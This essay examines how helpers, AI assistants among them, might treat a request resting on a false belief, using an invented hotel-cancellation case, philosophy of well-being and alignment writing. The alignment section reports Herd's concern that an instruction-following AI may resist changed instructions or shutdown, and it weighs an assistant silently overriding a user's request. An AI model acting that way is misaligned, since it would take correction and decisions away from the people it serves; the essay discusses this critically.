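# Requests That Rest on a False Belief: Doing What Was Said, What an Informed Person Would Want, or What the Person Decides Once Told

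## A request that rests on a false belief, and three ways to be faithful to it

Those who act for others, such as secretaries, bank clerks, lawyers, doctors and now AI assistants, sometimes receive requests that people would not have made had they known the facts. A helper who notices this has to decide what to do. In an invented case, Ana tells her assistant, "Cancel my Lisbon hotel, the conference has moved online." The assistant knows that the conference has not moved and that Ana misread an announcement about another event.

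If the assistant does what Ana said, she loses the room. If it does what she would want if she knew the facts, she keeps the room, because she booked it to attend a conference that will still take place in Lisbon. The assistant can also tell her about the mistake and let her decide. She would probably say to keep the room, but she may have been dreading the trip, be glad of an excuse, and still want to cancel. Each option is arguably faithful to Ana, because the first follows her words, the second serves her purpose, and the third respects her right to make up her own mind.

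The *request* is the single instruction as Ana gave it, here to cancel the hotel. The *grounding belief* is the belief without which she would not have made the request, here that the conference has moved online. Her *informed want* is what she would want done if someone corrected that belief. *Disclosure* means telling her that the belief is false, before acting or while there is still time to undo the act. An assistant who keeps the room without telling her engages in *silent substitution* and may be accused of paternalism, of overriding her for her own good.

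An assistant can be right about the grounding belief and still be wrong about the informed want. Without her false belief, Ana would have packed instead of writing to her assistant, but that doesn't mean she would want to keep the room. People put up with plans they would happily drop, and don't ask to drop them until something seems to release them. So if Ana hears the truth and still wants to cancel, the assistant was right about the grounding belief but may have been wrong about the informed want. Or a few days of believing she was free may have changed what she wants, in which case the assistant's guess was correct when made and is now out of date.

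Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe this structure in symbols in *BASIS*, a test of how well AI agents handle such requests. A user sees part of the situation (*o*), forms a belief (*b*) and issues a request (*g*), while the true state of things is *s\**. A "belief-reality mismatch" exists when some assumption in *b* that matters to the task is inconsistent with *s\**. In their example, a programmer sees an error message about a missing module, concludes that the package is absent, and asks the agent to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment, so reinstalling it would fit the programmer's belief without fixing the error. A grounding belief is somewhat narrower than a mismatch because *g* has to depend on it. A person can be wrong about something relevant and still make the same request once corrected.

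It is hard to say how common such requests are. Ruan and colleagues annotated real coding sessions and judged about 47% of the instructions incomplete or incorrect for the underlying task. That figure includes both users who left something out and users who had something wrong, so it is at best an upper limit on how often requests rest on false beliefs, and only for programmers.

### Problems that look similar

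If Ana says "Lisbon" but means Porto, that is a slip of the tongue. If she has two bookings in Lisbon, her wording is ambiguous. If she asks for "a hotel near the venue" without giving dates, a detail is missing. In these cases, the assistant can read the request back and she will fix it herself. Reading it back doesn't help when the request rests on a false belief. If the assistant asks "Cancel the Lisbon hotel?", Ana will say yes, because those words express exactly what she intends.

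Disagreement about values is also different, because it involves no false belief. If Ana knows that the conference is in Lisbon and would rather stay at home, but the assistant thinks her career needs the trip, the assistant can argue with her but has no missing fact to disclose.

Contract lawyers make a similar distinction. *Mistake*, a chapter on the law of contract, reports broad consensus on separating "misunderstandings", which prevent the parties from forming an agreement, from "mistaken assumptions", which concern something relevant to the decision to enter one. Some writers call the first mistakes as to terms and the second, which include Ana's, mistakes as to motive.

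Researchers on language models also need to distinguish these requests from questions with a false presupposition. Someone who asks who won the marathon at the 1940 Olympics cannot get a correct answer, because the Games never took place. Ana's request, by contrast, can be fulfilled. The hotel will cancel the room, and nothing in the process will alert anyone to the error.

### What the person can be wrong about

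A person can be wrong about *which object they mean*. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an essay on what a very powerful AI should aim at, imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says a well-meaning friend might hand over box B, advise Fred to ask for it, open both boxes and let him look, or give him box A so that he learns to choose more carefully. The friend could also make Fred's belief true by quietly moving the diamond into box A, but Ana's assistant has no similar option because it cannot move the conference. Yudkowsky thinks the Fred who knows where the diamond is differs so little from the actual Fred that people skip the extrapolation and say that Fred wants box B. He calls this a short "distance", meaning that Fred would readily agree once someone explained. He thinks that in everyday life a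 friend should extrapolate no further than that.

A person can be wrong about *whether the means will work*, as when someone asks how to drive a screw with a hammer. Internet forums call it an XY problem when a user settles on a bad method and asks for help with the method instead of the problem. *XYBench* (Yerukola, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) contains 8,115 such queries, most of them synthetic. Among the real queries from two families of technical and hobby forums, between 43% and 59% came from users fixed on a wrong approach, 25% to 32% from users who lacked a concept they needed, 10% to 16% from users with a false belief about how something works, and 6% to 10% from users fixed on a particular tool or piece of syntax. The researchers looked for threads in which somebody had already mentioned an XY problem, so these shares reflect what forum regulars notice. The categories also overlap,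 since a user fixed on a wrong approach usually believes that it will work.

Pollack (1986), in *A Model of Plan Inference*, objected that existing programs for guessing a speaker's plan assumed that the speaker and listener had identical beliefs about what each action does. Such a program has no principled way to respond to a question based on a plan that cannot work.

A person can be wrong about *what will follow*. For example, a man asks his bank to close an old account, not realizing that his employer still pays his salary into it. The clerk has the right account, and closing it will tidy up the man's affairs as he hopes, but it will also disrupt his salary payments.

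A person can also be wrong about *whether the reason for asking is true*, as Ana is. *The Institutes of Justinian*, the sixth-century textbook of Roman law, discusses this mistake in wills, along with others. A wrong name does no harm if nobody doubts whom the testator meant, and a wrong description does no harm if it is clear which thing he meant to give. A wrong reason does even less harm. If he leaves something to Titius "because he looked after my affairs while I was away", Titius takes it even if he never did so. But if the testator writes the reason as a condition, leaving it to Titius *if* he has looked after the testator's affairs, Titius takes it only if he has.

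Under the rules on names and descriptions, courts follow what the testator meant rather than his exact words. Under the rule on reasons, the gift stands even though he might well have withheld it had he known the truth. (He is dead by the time the will takes effect, so nobody can tell him and ask again.) The difference between "because" and "if" also matters in the Lisbon case. Had Ana said "Cancel the hotel if the conference has moved online", the assistant would have kept the room by doing what she said. Instead, she gave her reason as a fact. Much of the disagreement between doing what was said and doing what she would want is over whether a helper should treat a reason like hers as an unstated condition.

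Of these mistakes, a false reason makes the three answers differ most. When Fred names the wrong box, handing him box B and telling him about it almost always both get him the diamond. Mistakes about means cause nearly as little disagreement, because the person's own goal counts against the request. *Misinformation, subjectivism, and the rational criticizability of desire* (Jian, 2020) makes the corresponding point about desires. Even followers of Hume, who decline to criticize anyone's ultimate ends, can easily reject a misinformed desire for a means, since pursuing the wrong means wastes effort that the person wants to spend on the end. A misinformed desire for something as an end in itself is harder for them to dismiss. When the mistake is about means, a helper can also often compromise by explaining the method the user asked for and recommending a better one in the same reply.

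The gap is wider when a request has unforeseen consequences, because the man at the bank might decide, once he knows about them, that he can move his salary and still wants the account closed. It is wider still when the reason for the request is false. The assistant would succeed in doing exactly what Ana described, but correcting her belief removes the only reason she gave, and the assistant has to guess whether she had others. The possible outcomes are also opposites, since she either has a room in Lisbon or does not.

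### Where the three answers fall on Gabriel's list

The same choice arises in work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the right goals. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) asks what such a system should do "if I lack important information about my situation", and distinguishes six things its designers could align it with. The last column of the table below applies them to Ana.

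| Target | The system does | Ana's hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what the person tells it to do | Cancel |
| Expressed intentions | what the person intends it to do | Cancel, since she meant what she said |
| Revealed preferences | what the person's behavior shows that she prefers | Keep, if she goes every year; cancel, if she usually drops out |
| Informed preferences | what the person would want if rational and informed | Keep, probably |
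| Interest or well-being | what is objectively best for the person | Depends on whether the trip would do her good |
| Values | what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines that | Depends, for instance, on whether she promised to speak |

Gabriel favors values, expressed as principles that leave room for a person's directions within limits. *A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel, 2025) adds that these principles should come out of fair processes. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) repeats the list and warns that preferences may be "underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive". A survey of the field, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), found that researchers use the terms values, goals and preferences interchangeably.

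Doing what was said covers instructions and, in Ana's case, expressed intentions as well. Gabriel moves from instructions to intentions because of the danger of excessive literalism, and his example is King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold. Midas is an odd example of that danger, because he meant what he said and was wrong about what would follow. A servant who understood his intentions perfectly could still have ruined him. Gabriel does later allow that intentions may be "irrational or misinformed". One could reply that Ana really intends to avoid paying for a room she will not use, but a helper who reads her intention that generously has already begun to work out what she would want if informed.

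The informed want is a kind of informed preference, but it is less demanding than Gabriel's version, in which the person is rational as well as informed. To find Ana's informed want, the assistant changes one belief and whatever follows from it, and leaves the rest of her as she is. This is *minimal correction*. *Full idealization* is far more ambitious, because it means working out what she would want if she had all relevant information and made no errors of reasoning. Gabriel has two worries about informed preferences. The first is that the system must apply a corrective filter to the preferences it observes, and so goes beyond the evidence. This applies to Ana too, since nothing she has said or done settles what she would say if she knew. The second is that a fully informed person may still want to harm herself or someone else, which has little bearing on Ana's hotel request.

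Engineers have tools for some of these targets. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) links inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from behavior, with revealed preferences, and suggests that methods for removing cognitive biases might count as attempts to find informed preferences. Those methods might not help Ana, because she misread an announcement and could still ask to cancel even if an assistant removed every bias from her reasoning.

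Disclosure has no row of its own because the entries on Gabriel's list are aims for a system, and telling Ana the truth is a step the assistant takes before choosing an aim. Once she has heard it and answered, her instruction, her intention and her informed want will normally coincide, at least about the conference, so the assistant no longer has to choose among them. This requires that the assistant can reach Ana and has time to wait for her answer. Gabriel expects that powerful AI systems may work too fast for people to direct them immediately and continuously, in which case the systems would have to make sound decisions by default.

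## The case for doing what was said

If the assistant cannot reach Ana, or is unsure whether to bother her, the simplest policy is to cancel the hotel. The booking and the money are hers, and she has decided. On this view, the decision is hers to make even though it rests on an unfortunate mistake about the conference.

People rarely give their helpers all their reasons, and they don't owe them any. Ana may have had several reasons and given the one that was quickest to type. An assistant who cancels only when her reasons check out is approving her decisions instead of carrying them out. People often take jobs with false beliefs about the manager or book holidays with false beliefs about the weather. If every such belief made the decision less their own and passed it to whoever was better informed, they would control very little of their own lives. The assistant can still tell Ana that her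 belief is false, since hearing a fact doesn't take away her authority to decide.

Ana also plans on the assumption that the assistant will do what she asks. After sending the message, she may promise to look after her sister's children that week, or spend the refund. If the assistant sometimes keeps rooms she told it to cancel, she has to check after every request, and it doesn't save her much work.

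Following instructions makes it easier to hold a helper to account. Anyone can compare Ana's message with the booking record to see whether the assistant did what she asked. If the assistant's job is instead to do what she would have wanted, the records no longer show whether it did so, and the two of them have to argue about a hypothetical. English law has a similar rule for banks, which under *Philipp v Barclays* (2023) must ordinarily carry out a customer's clear payment instruction even if a fraudster tricked the customer into giving it.

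A helper who is allowed to depart from instructions can also abuse that permission. Suppose the assistant works for a travel agency that earns commission on completed stays. The assistant keeps the room and tells Ana that she would have wanted it. That may be true, but Ana cannot tell whether the assistant kept the room for her sake or for the commission. An assistant who forgot to cancel could offer the same excuse.

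Finally, the helper may be wrong. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that the conference is still in Lisbon, and 80% sure that Ana would want the room if it is. Keeping the room is then right with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so an assistant who is confident at each step would still be wrong more than a quarter of the time. Keeping the room is still the better choice unless wrongly overriding Ana is more than about 2.6 times as bad as wrongly obeying her. Milli and colleagues have modelled a similar trade-off for robots. Someone who cares about ownership and accountability might accept that ratio for a hotel room. The risk of error is a stronger reason for a general policy of following instructions, because a helper whose confidence is misplaced usually can't tell, and will depart from instructions when it shouldn't.

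### The words, the intention and the present want

"Doing what was said" can mean three things. In the strictest sense, the assistant follows the *literal words*. Read literally, "my Lisbon hotel" is a building that Ana owns, and her message gives no dates. This version leaves no room for sensible interpretation, and critics of obedience often have it in mind. *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (Jo, De Simone and colleagues, 2026) begins with the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to do his cleaning and falls asleep. The broom keeps hauling buckets of water until the room floods. Mickey never meant to flood the room, so the broom also failed to do what he intended.

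In a second version, the assistant follows the *intention the words express*, so it can use everything it knows about what Ana meant. It cancels the reservation for the week of the conference before the hotel starts charging a fee, and leaves her summer booking in Lisbon alone.

The most generous version aims at Ana's *present want in a narrow sense*, meaning what she wants now, given what she now believes, whether or not she has said so. She presumably no longer wants her flight, so the assistant can offer to cancel that too.

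Under all three versions, the assistant cancels the hotel, because Ana's mistake is about the conference and none of the versions lets the assistant act on a fact she doesn't know.

### Why some AI researchers prefer to aim for obedience

Among people who work on AI alignment, safety is a further motive for preferring instructions. *Beren's essay on obedience and alignment* sorts opinion into two camps: those who want AI systems only to execute the instructions people give them, and those who want the systems to embody a set of ethical values and principles.

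The computer scientist Boaz Barak broadly favors doing what was said. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he wrote that alignment is about "robust reasonable compliance" and not about loving humanity. *Machines of Faithful Obedience*, published a few months later, describes his ideal AI, whose only goal is obedience. This AI follows "not just the words but our intent", even in situations that nobody foresaw, so Barak rejects the literal version of the position. People can also question the AI or examine its internal workings, and get an accurate account of what it did, what it observed and why. Without such an account, they couldn't hold it responsible for following instructions.

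The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* that engineers should mostly avoid building AI systems that pursue long-term goals of their own and optimize for them extremely hard, because even a small flaw in those goals may be a serious problem. He thinks engineers should aim instead for systems that follow instructions safely, where slightly flawed motives do less damage.

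Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, adds a forecast. He expects the developers of the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most kinds of thinking that people do, to rely mainly on instruction-following, whatever anyone advises. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, he lists its advantages:

- It is the default choice if AGI arrives soon.
- The people who build the system keep control of it.
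- They can correct it to some degree, so they don't have to get everything right on the first real try.
- They can instruct it to be honest and to help with its own alignment.

He would probably choose it over aligning the first AGI with human values, though he would rather nobody built one yet.

Herd has also become less confident that instruction-following is easy. A system trained to complete its latest instruction has a reason to resist attempts to change that instruction. His best fix is a standing order that puts accepting future commands ahead of the current task. But then the system has a reason to avoid being shut down, since it couldn't accept commands afterwards, so he adds a higher-ranking order to shut down when told to. He says this feels like "a clumsy hack". He also worries about users who trick the system into obeying them, and about developers who train it both to obey and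 to refuse, with results that are hard to predict. And an AGI may faithfully follow instructions that are foolish or "accidentally catastrophic", which would include many requests that rest on a false belief.

Barak, Carlsmith and Herd make a reasonable case against giving a powerful AI its own picture of what is good for people, but keeping Ana's hotel room requires much less than that. The assistant needs to know where a conference is and what people usually do with rooms at conferences they plan to attend. It doesn't need long-term goals or a theory of human values. The safety argument is therefore strong against full idealization but weak against minimal correction, unless allowing small corrections tends to lead to allowing large ones. That could happen, but it needs its own evidence. The distinction between following instructions and having a picture of people's values is also blurry,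 because an AI has to learn a good deal about people's values to work out what their instructions mean.

Paul Christiano's definition of alignment supports cancelling less than it seems to. In 2018, he defined an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its operator wants it to do. By this definition, an AI that buys apples because it believes the operator likes them is aligned even if the operator prefers oranges. But "wants" is ambiguous. In the discussion that followed, Christiano distinguished what a user "currently wants" in some narrow sense from what the user "actually wants" in some idealized sense, and said he meant the idealized sense.

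Wei Dai objected that most people would not read him that way, because in everyday use "want" and "values" mean someone's current understanding of what they want. On that reading, an AI could count as aligned while helping a user do something harmful that the user wants only because they are mistaken about their own values. Dai thought such failures were too important for a definition of alignment to leave out.

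So neither of them argued that an AI should ultimately serve what the user currently wants. Christiano thought that even ordinary English involves "at least mild idealization". He wrote that we would say a helper had made a mistake if they failed to notice or communicate a crucial consideration that would have completely changed our minds about what we wanted. By that standard, an assistant who cancels Ana's room without mentioning the conference has made a mistake. Someone defending the cancellation has to rely on Barak's emphasis on obedience or on the everyday arguments about Ana's authority, not on Christiano's definition.

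### Requests people make before they know what they want

The main objection to doing what was said is that a request often doesn't fully state what someone intends. Jo and colleagues draw on research in behavioral science and human-computer interaction to argue that people often bring an AI assistant an abstract goal and make it concrete only by working on it. A user who asks for an essay may not have decided what it should argue. Someone who asks for productivity advice may be burnt out and not realize it. If the assistant immediately produces a polished answer, it makes decisions the user hasn't made yet.

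Jo and colleagues describe three ways this goes wrong. In *premature execution*, the system acts before the user has formed an intention. In *false satisfaction*, the exchange feels successful at the time but works against the user's longer-term goals. In *anchoring*, the system's first suggestion limits what the user considers afterward. Jo and colleagues want AI systems to work out what stage of a task the user has reached and respond accordingly, for instance by asking a writer about the main idea before drafting. The system would show the user which stage it had inferred and let the user go back.

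Their own evidence is thin, because they are mostly setting out an agenda. They tried two existing training methods, CollabLLM and Star-Gate, on realistic scenarios and judged the results qualitatively. Models trained with CollabLLM often delivered finished work too early, while those trained with Star-Gate tended to ask generic and sometimes unnecessary questions. Still, few people who have used an AI assistant will doubt the problem exists.

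The best reply is that a helper can follow a request as far as it goes. If the user hasn't decided what the essay should argue, the assistant has no instruction to follow on that point, and if it picks an argument, it makes a decision that belongs to the user. This is the ownership argument again, and Jo and colleagues rely on something close to it when they complain that such systems take away the user's agency. Unsettled goals are also a problem for anyone who prefers to serve an informed want, because a person who hasn't formed a goal may not have a definite informed want either.

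The reply works less well for the student who asks for the solution to a problem set, because that request is definite. Jo and colleagues would prefer the assistant to help the student understand the material, but they admit that it can't tell from the question alone whether it is talking to a student or to an engineer who needs the answer for work. They also concede that usability and paternalism are in tension, and that some users will not welcome being made to reflect. Someone who defends following instructions can fairly say that an adult who asks for a solution should get one.

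Ana's request is definite too, and the measures that Jo and colleagues propose show how it differs from the essay. They score premature execution by multiplying three quantities at each step of a conversation and adding up the results:

*how firmly the system commits itself × (1 − how clear the user is) × how much revision follows*

Jo and colleagues suggest estimating clarity from signs such as specific wording and a lack of hedging. Ana's request is about as clear as a request can be, so the middle term is close to zero and so is the score, however much trouble the cancellation causes her. They score false satisfaction by how far the user's satisfaction falls between the end of the conversation and some later date. Ana's case would score high on that measure, since she will be pleased with the confirmation email and much less pleased when her colleagues write to her from Lisbon. But they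 note that developers rarely have data from after a conversation ends. A company that asks users to rate each conversation as it closes would record the cancellation as a success.

### Harm that cannot be undone, and a helper who says nothing

Doing what was said works worst when nobody can reverse the result. Jo and colleagues warn that premature execution becomes much more serious once AI systems send emails and make purchases instead of just writing text. If every hotel in Lisbon is full that week, Ana can't get a room back, even with a clear record of who was at fault. Predictability is valuable largely because it lets people notice and correct their errors, which doesn't help someone who finds out too late.

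Barak recognizes a version of this problem on a far larger scale when he worries about "overly obedient AI" in the hands of governments. His example of the kind of person such systems would replace is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in 1983 who judged an early-warning system's report of American missiles to be a false alarm. An order to retaliate would have rested on a false belief, and a perfectly obedient subordinate would have carried it out. Barak proposes keeping people involved in high-stakes decisions and making government AIs put the constitution and other laws first. The second safeguard might not help in a case like Petrov's, because a lawful order can rest on a false alarm.

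The position is also weak when the helper knows the truth and could easily share it, but follows the instruction without telling the person. The arguments from ownership, predictability, accountability and abuse are reasons not to replace Ana's decision with the helper's, but they don't justify keeping the facts from her. The assistant might be wrong about the conference, but that is only a reason to say "I think it's still in Lisbon" instead of stating it as fact.

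A defender could answer that interruptions burden the user. Jo and colleagues suggest that a system decide whether to seek more context by minimizing E[*M*] + λ*C*, where E[*M*] is the expected harm from a wrong response, *C* is the burden of asking, such as the user's impatience, and λ is the weight the designer gives that burden. Telling Ana takes one sentence and a wrong cancellation loses her the room, so λ would have to be very large to justify silence. Herd would add a similar check to instruction-following by having the system predict the likely outcome of a major request before carrying it out. Barak's faithful AI would give Ana an accurate answer if she asked whether the conference had moved, but she believes it has, so she has no reason to ask.

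## The case for doing what the person would want if correctly informed

Ana asks the assistant to cancel the Lisbon room only because she wants to avoid paying for a room she can't use, and she wrongly believes she can't use this one. Canceling it would follow her request but wouldn't serve her aim. People who favor doing what she would want if correctly informed can therefore agree that her aims are up to her, and they think the assistant should keep the room because of those aims.

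In Yudkowsky's story about two boxes, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his "volition". A friend who hands over box A respects Fred's decision but leaves him without the diamond.

Philosophers developed this idea mainly as a theory of what is good for a person. Heathwood (2014) describes its simplest form in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*: what is good in itself for people is getting what they want. The theory is attractive partly because it ties a person's good to things the person could care about. It is hard to believe that a helper benefits Ana by giving her things that will never interest her. The obvious difficulty is that people want things out of ignorance, so informed-desire theories count only the wants a person would have, or would approve of, if they knew more.

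### A glass of petrol

Bernard Williams discusses the best-known example in *Internal and external reasons*. A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the petrol in front of him is gin. Williams finds it "very odd" to say that the man has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, and more natural to say that he has no reason to, although he thinks he has.

Williams sees some merit in the other answer, because if the man drinks the petrol, his reasons explain what he did just as they would if the petrol were gin, and he is acting rationally given his false belief. But Williams thinks that when we say what reasons someone has, we should also be saying what that person could correctly conclude by deliberating. His rule is that a desire gives a person no reason to act if the desire depends on a false belief, or if the person wrongly believes that the act will help satisfy it.

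The petrol case fits either half of the rule, depending on how we describe what the man wants. If he wants to drink what is in this bottle, his desire depends on a false belief. If he wants to drink gin, the desire is sound and he is only mistaken about how to satisfy it. The second description is more useful to a helper, who can still satisfy that desire by finding some gin. Ana's request can also be described in two ways, as a desire to cancel the hotel and as a desire to avoid wasting money on it.

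Nearly everyone who bases reasons on desires discounts the desire for the petrol, though their explanations differ. Jian cites Brandt, Railton, Sobel and Michael Smith alongside Williams. Sobel and Railton think a misinformed desire shows only that a person favors a thing as they imagine it. The man likes gin, but he doesn't like what is in the glass. Jian thinks this works for theories based on what people enjoy, but not for theories based on what they are motivated to bring about, since the man sincerely wants a glass of gin. Jian's own explanation is that nothing could fulfill a desire for the gin in this glass, just as nothing could fulfill the European explorers' desire to discover a golden kingdom in South America. Ana's case is a little different because the hotel can cancel her booking. To apply Jian's explanation to her, we have to describe her as wanting to get rid of the room she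 doesn't need, and there is no such room.

Heathwood is one of the few who disagree. In his example, a man longs for a slice of cherry pie, not knowing that he has become severely allergic to cherries. Most desire theorists would say that the desire doesn't count because he would lose it if he knew. Heathwood counts it. He says that eating the pie is good for the man in itself but bad for him all things considered, because being ill will frustrate many of his other desires. He thinks an advantage of this view is that it doesn't require guessing whether the man would really stop wanting pie if he knew. For a helper, though, the disagreement makes little difference, since both sides would keep the pie away from him.

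### Wanting something for itself and wanting it as a means

The pie and hotel cases also differ in that the man wants the pie for itself, while Ana, as far as her message shows, wants the cancellation only for what it will achieve. Heathwood gives the example of a woman who hopes for snow in the mountains only so that the skiing will be good on her trip. It snows, but she has had to call off the trip, so she is no better off. The usual conclusion is that getting what one wants contributes directly to one's good only when one wants it for itself.

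Heathwood points out that it isn't always clear whether people benefit from getting something they want only as a means. A father wants to see A's on his son's report card, perhaps only because of what they will lead to, yet it seems good for him when they arrive. Still, in simple cases like Ana's, it matters most whether the person wants something only as a means or also for its own sake. If Ana wants to cancel only as a means, the assistant takes nothing of value from her by not cancelling, so long as keeping the room serves her purpose better. But if she also wants to stay at home for its own sake, she will still want that after her belief about the conference is corrected, and the assistant has to weigh it against her reasons for going.

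### The definitions, from Sidgwick to Railton

In *The Methods of Ethics*, the philosopher Henry Sidgwick started from Hobbes's claim that whatever a man desires is what he calls good. Sidgwick objected that people often desire things they know are bad for them on the whole, such as champagne that is sure to disagree with them, because they foresee the bad effects without feeling them in advance. What they desire may also disappoint them. He therefore replaced the desired with the *desirable*, which he defined as what a person would desire if they thought they could get it by voluntary action and had a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what having it would be like. The more desirable the thing, the more strongly they would desire it under those conditions.

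Something can be exactly as pleasant as forecast and still have terrible consequences, so Sidgwick added a definition of a person's *good on the whole*. It is what the person would now desire and seek on the whole if they accurately foresaw all the consequences of every course open to them and adequately realized them in imagination. Sidgwick specified "now" because some conduct changes what people want. A man may sink into the life of "a contented pig" and never regret it, but Sidgwick did not think the lack of regret proved that he had chosen well.

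Sidgwick called it "somewhat paradoxical" to claim that ordinary people mean anything as elaborate as this definition when they talk about someone's good, though he allowed that it was an intelligible way of making their meaning precise. It also had the advantage of defining good entirely in terms of facts, actual or hypothetical. But he thought it closer to common sense that a person's good has authority over their other desires, and preferred to define it as what they would desire if their desires were in harmony with reason and they considered only their own existence.

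John Rawls applied the idea to whole lives in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). As Heathwood quotes him, a person's good is determined by the most rational long-term plan of life for that person. They would choose this plan after carefully considering, with all the relevant facts, what it would be like to live out each available plan and which would best satisfy their "more fundamental desires". On this account, one hotel booking isn't enough to settle what is good for Ana, though for most bookings the larger plan will make no difference.

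According to Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, Richard Brandt proposed in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) that "good" should mean rational to desire, and that a thing is rational to desire if a person would desire it after "cognitive psychotherapy". In this process, the person draws on the accepted science of the day, factual claims justified by publicly accessible evidence, and logic. They then repeatedly and vividly picture each piece of information that could have a specific effect on their desires. Nobody may sway them with praise or rewards. Loeb (1995) quotes Brandt's shorter version, in which rational desires are those that survive "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic". Rosati (1995) notes that Brandt asks only for *available* information, so his is not quite a full-information theory. This makes his standard easier for a helper to use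 than the others, because Ana's assistant can look up the conference website but cannot foresee how the trip will turn out.

In *Well-Being* (1986), James Griffin thought it "doubtless true" that he would change much of what he wanted if he fully appreciated the nature of all possible objects of desire. But he saw a problem with giving people what their improved selves would want while leaving them unimproved. Griffin does not love caviar, though he might if he were informed. In a passage that Heathwood quotes, he says it would be no favor to give him caviar now, except as part of some sensible training for his palate.

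In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton proposed a definition that avoids this problem. He imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, together with full information about the laws of nature and about his own body, psychology, capacities, circumstances and history. This makes him A+, who knows himself and his surroundings completely and vividly and makes no mistakes in fitting means to ends. Railton then asks A+ what he would want A to want, or more generally to seek, if he were in A's actual condition and circumstances. The answer identifies the interests whose satisfaction is good for A. Put roughly, Railton says, a person's good is "what he would want himself to seek if he knew what he were doing".

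In Railton's example, a traveler called Lonnie feels miserable and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't realize that he is dehydrated and that milk will upset his stomach and make the dehydration worse. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this, as well as how little Lonnie likes clear liquids and what will happen if he goes without them. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to drink clear liquids.

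Railton adds that clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, his tastes and the available drinks, not because Lonnie-Plus would recommend them. Those facts also explain why Lonnie-Plus would recommend them. Railton compares this with radioactive decay. An ideally informed physicist would assign a certain probability to a sample decaying at a certain rate because physics makes that the probability. So a helper who knows that Lonnie is dehydrated can see why water would be better for him than milk without having to imagine a perfectly informed Lonnie.

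### What an informed person no longer needs

Railton words his question in a roundabout way to avoid a mistake in the simpler definition, that a person's good is whatever their informed self wants for itself. Philosophers call this mistake the *conditional fallacy*, after a 1978 article by Shope. Someone commits it by defining a fact about a person in terms of what would be true in an imagined situation, and overlooking that the situation would change that fact.

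Robertson (2003), in *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*, gives the example of a person who needs to look something up. Suppose we say a person has a reason to do something if and only if they would be motivated to do it if fully informed and rational. A person who lacks some information often has a good reason to go to the library. But their fully informed self already knows everything in the library, so has no motive to go. The definition therefore implies that nobody ever has a reason to find anything out.

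The same difficulty arises for the man with the petrol. Hyun (2015) points out in *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy* that he has an excellent reason to check what is in his glass, but no interest in checking once somebody tells him. Similarly, the informed Ana doesn't need a message about the conference, so an assistant who gave the actual Ana only what the informed Ana would want for herself would keep the room but never tell her why.

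Railton's version handles these cases because A+ gives advice. A+ has no use for more information but can see that A does. This *adviser model* goes by what a person's informed self would want their actual, uninformed self to want or do. It also handles Sobel's example, which Robertson discusses, of a food whose taste people are glad to have tried once but never want to try again. The informed self has tried it and wants no more, but would still recommend it to someone who hasn't. Griffin's informed self might similarly keep the caviar for himself. For Ana, the adviser might well want the assistant to both keep the room and send a message.

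Michael Smith contrasted the "advice model" with the "example model", in which the informed self sets an example for the actual person to follow. Johnson (1997) replied in *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational* that the example model could easily accommodate Smith's criticisms. The advice model may not fully escape the fallacy either. Railton admitted that A+ might be unable to set aside his own desires when imagining himself in A's place, and called this a measurement problem.

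A blog post, *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), gives an example from a philosophy class. Suppose A's strongest desire is to die if his mind ever becomes weaker than it was. A+ may well share this desire. But becoming A would be a catastrophic mental decline for A+, so he would want to die if he found himself in A's position, even though A's mind hasn't declined. The post discusses two repairs. One is to tie the desire to A's actual abilities, so that A+ wants only to be no less intelligent than A. The other is to ask A+ what he wants *on the hypothesis that he is A* and always has been. Either repair seems to work, and the problem would hardly arise for Ana, since her adviser differs from her mainly in having read the right announcement.

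Heathwood also worries that an adviser might despise the person they advise and wish them ill. We could stipulate that the adviser wants only what is good for the person, but that would make the definition of a person's good circular. This problem is serious for a definition but less so for a helper who corrects one belief, because people seldom despise their earlier selves after learning a single fact, such as where a conference is.

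### The Lisbon request as a calculation

For a single request, most of this theory comes down to choosing the act with the highest expected value. For each act, take every way things might be, multiply its probability by how much the person would value the act's result in that case, and add up the products:

*EV(a) = Σₛ P(s) × V(a, s)*

Here *a* is an act, *s* is a possible state of the world, *P* is a probability and *V* is a value. The request is the act that scores highest using the person's own probabilities. The informed want is the act that scores highest using corrected probabilities and the person's unchanged values. Heathwood traces part of the popularity of desire theories to this way of thinking about decisions. He quotes F. P. Ramsey, who in 1926 stipulated that "goods" would mean whatever a person ultimately desires. Likewise, the values in the formula describe what Ana cares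 about, regardless of the assistant's opinion of her priorities.

Suppose keeping the room is worth 10 to Ana if the conference is in person and −4 if it is online, because she would pay for a room she doesn't use. Cancelling is worth 0 either way. Ana misread the announcement and thinks there is a 5% chance that the conference is in person. The assistant has checked and puts the chance at 98%.

| Act | In person | Online | Expected value at 5% | Expected value at 98% |
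|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the room | 10 | −4 | −3.3 | 9.72 |
| Cancel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 5%, keeping the room is worth 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × (−4) = −3.3, so Ana sensibly asks to cancel. At 98%, it is worth 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−4) = 9.72, so she would keep it. She and her assistant disagree only about the probability.

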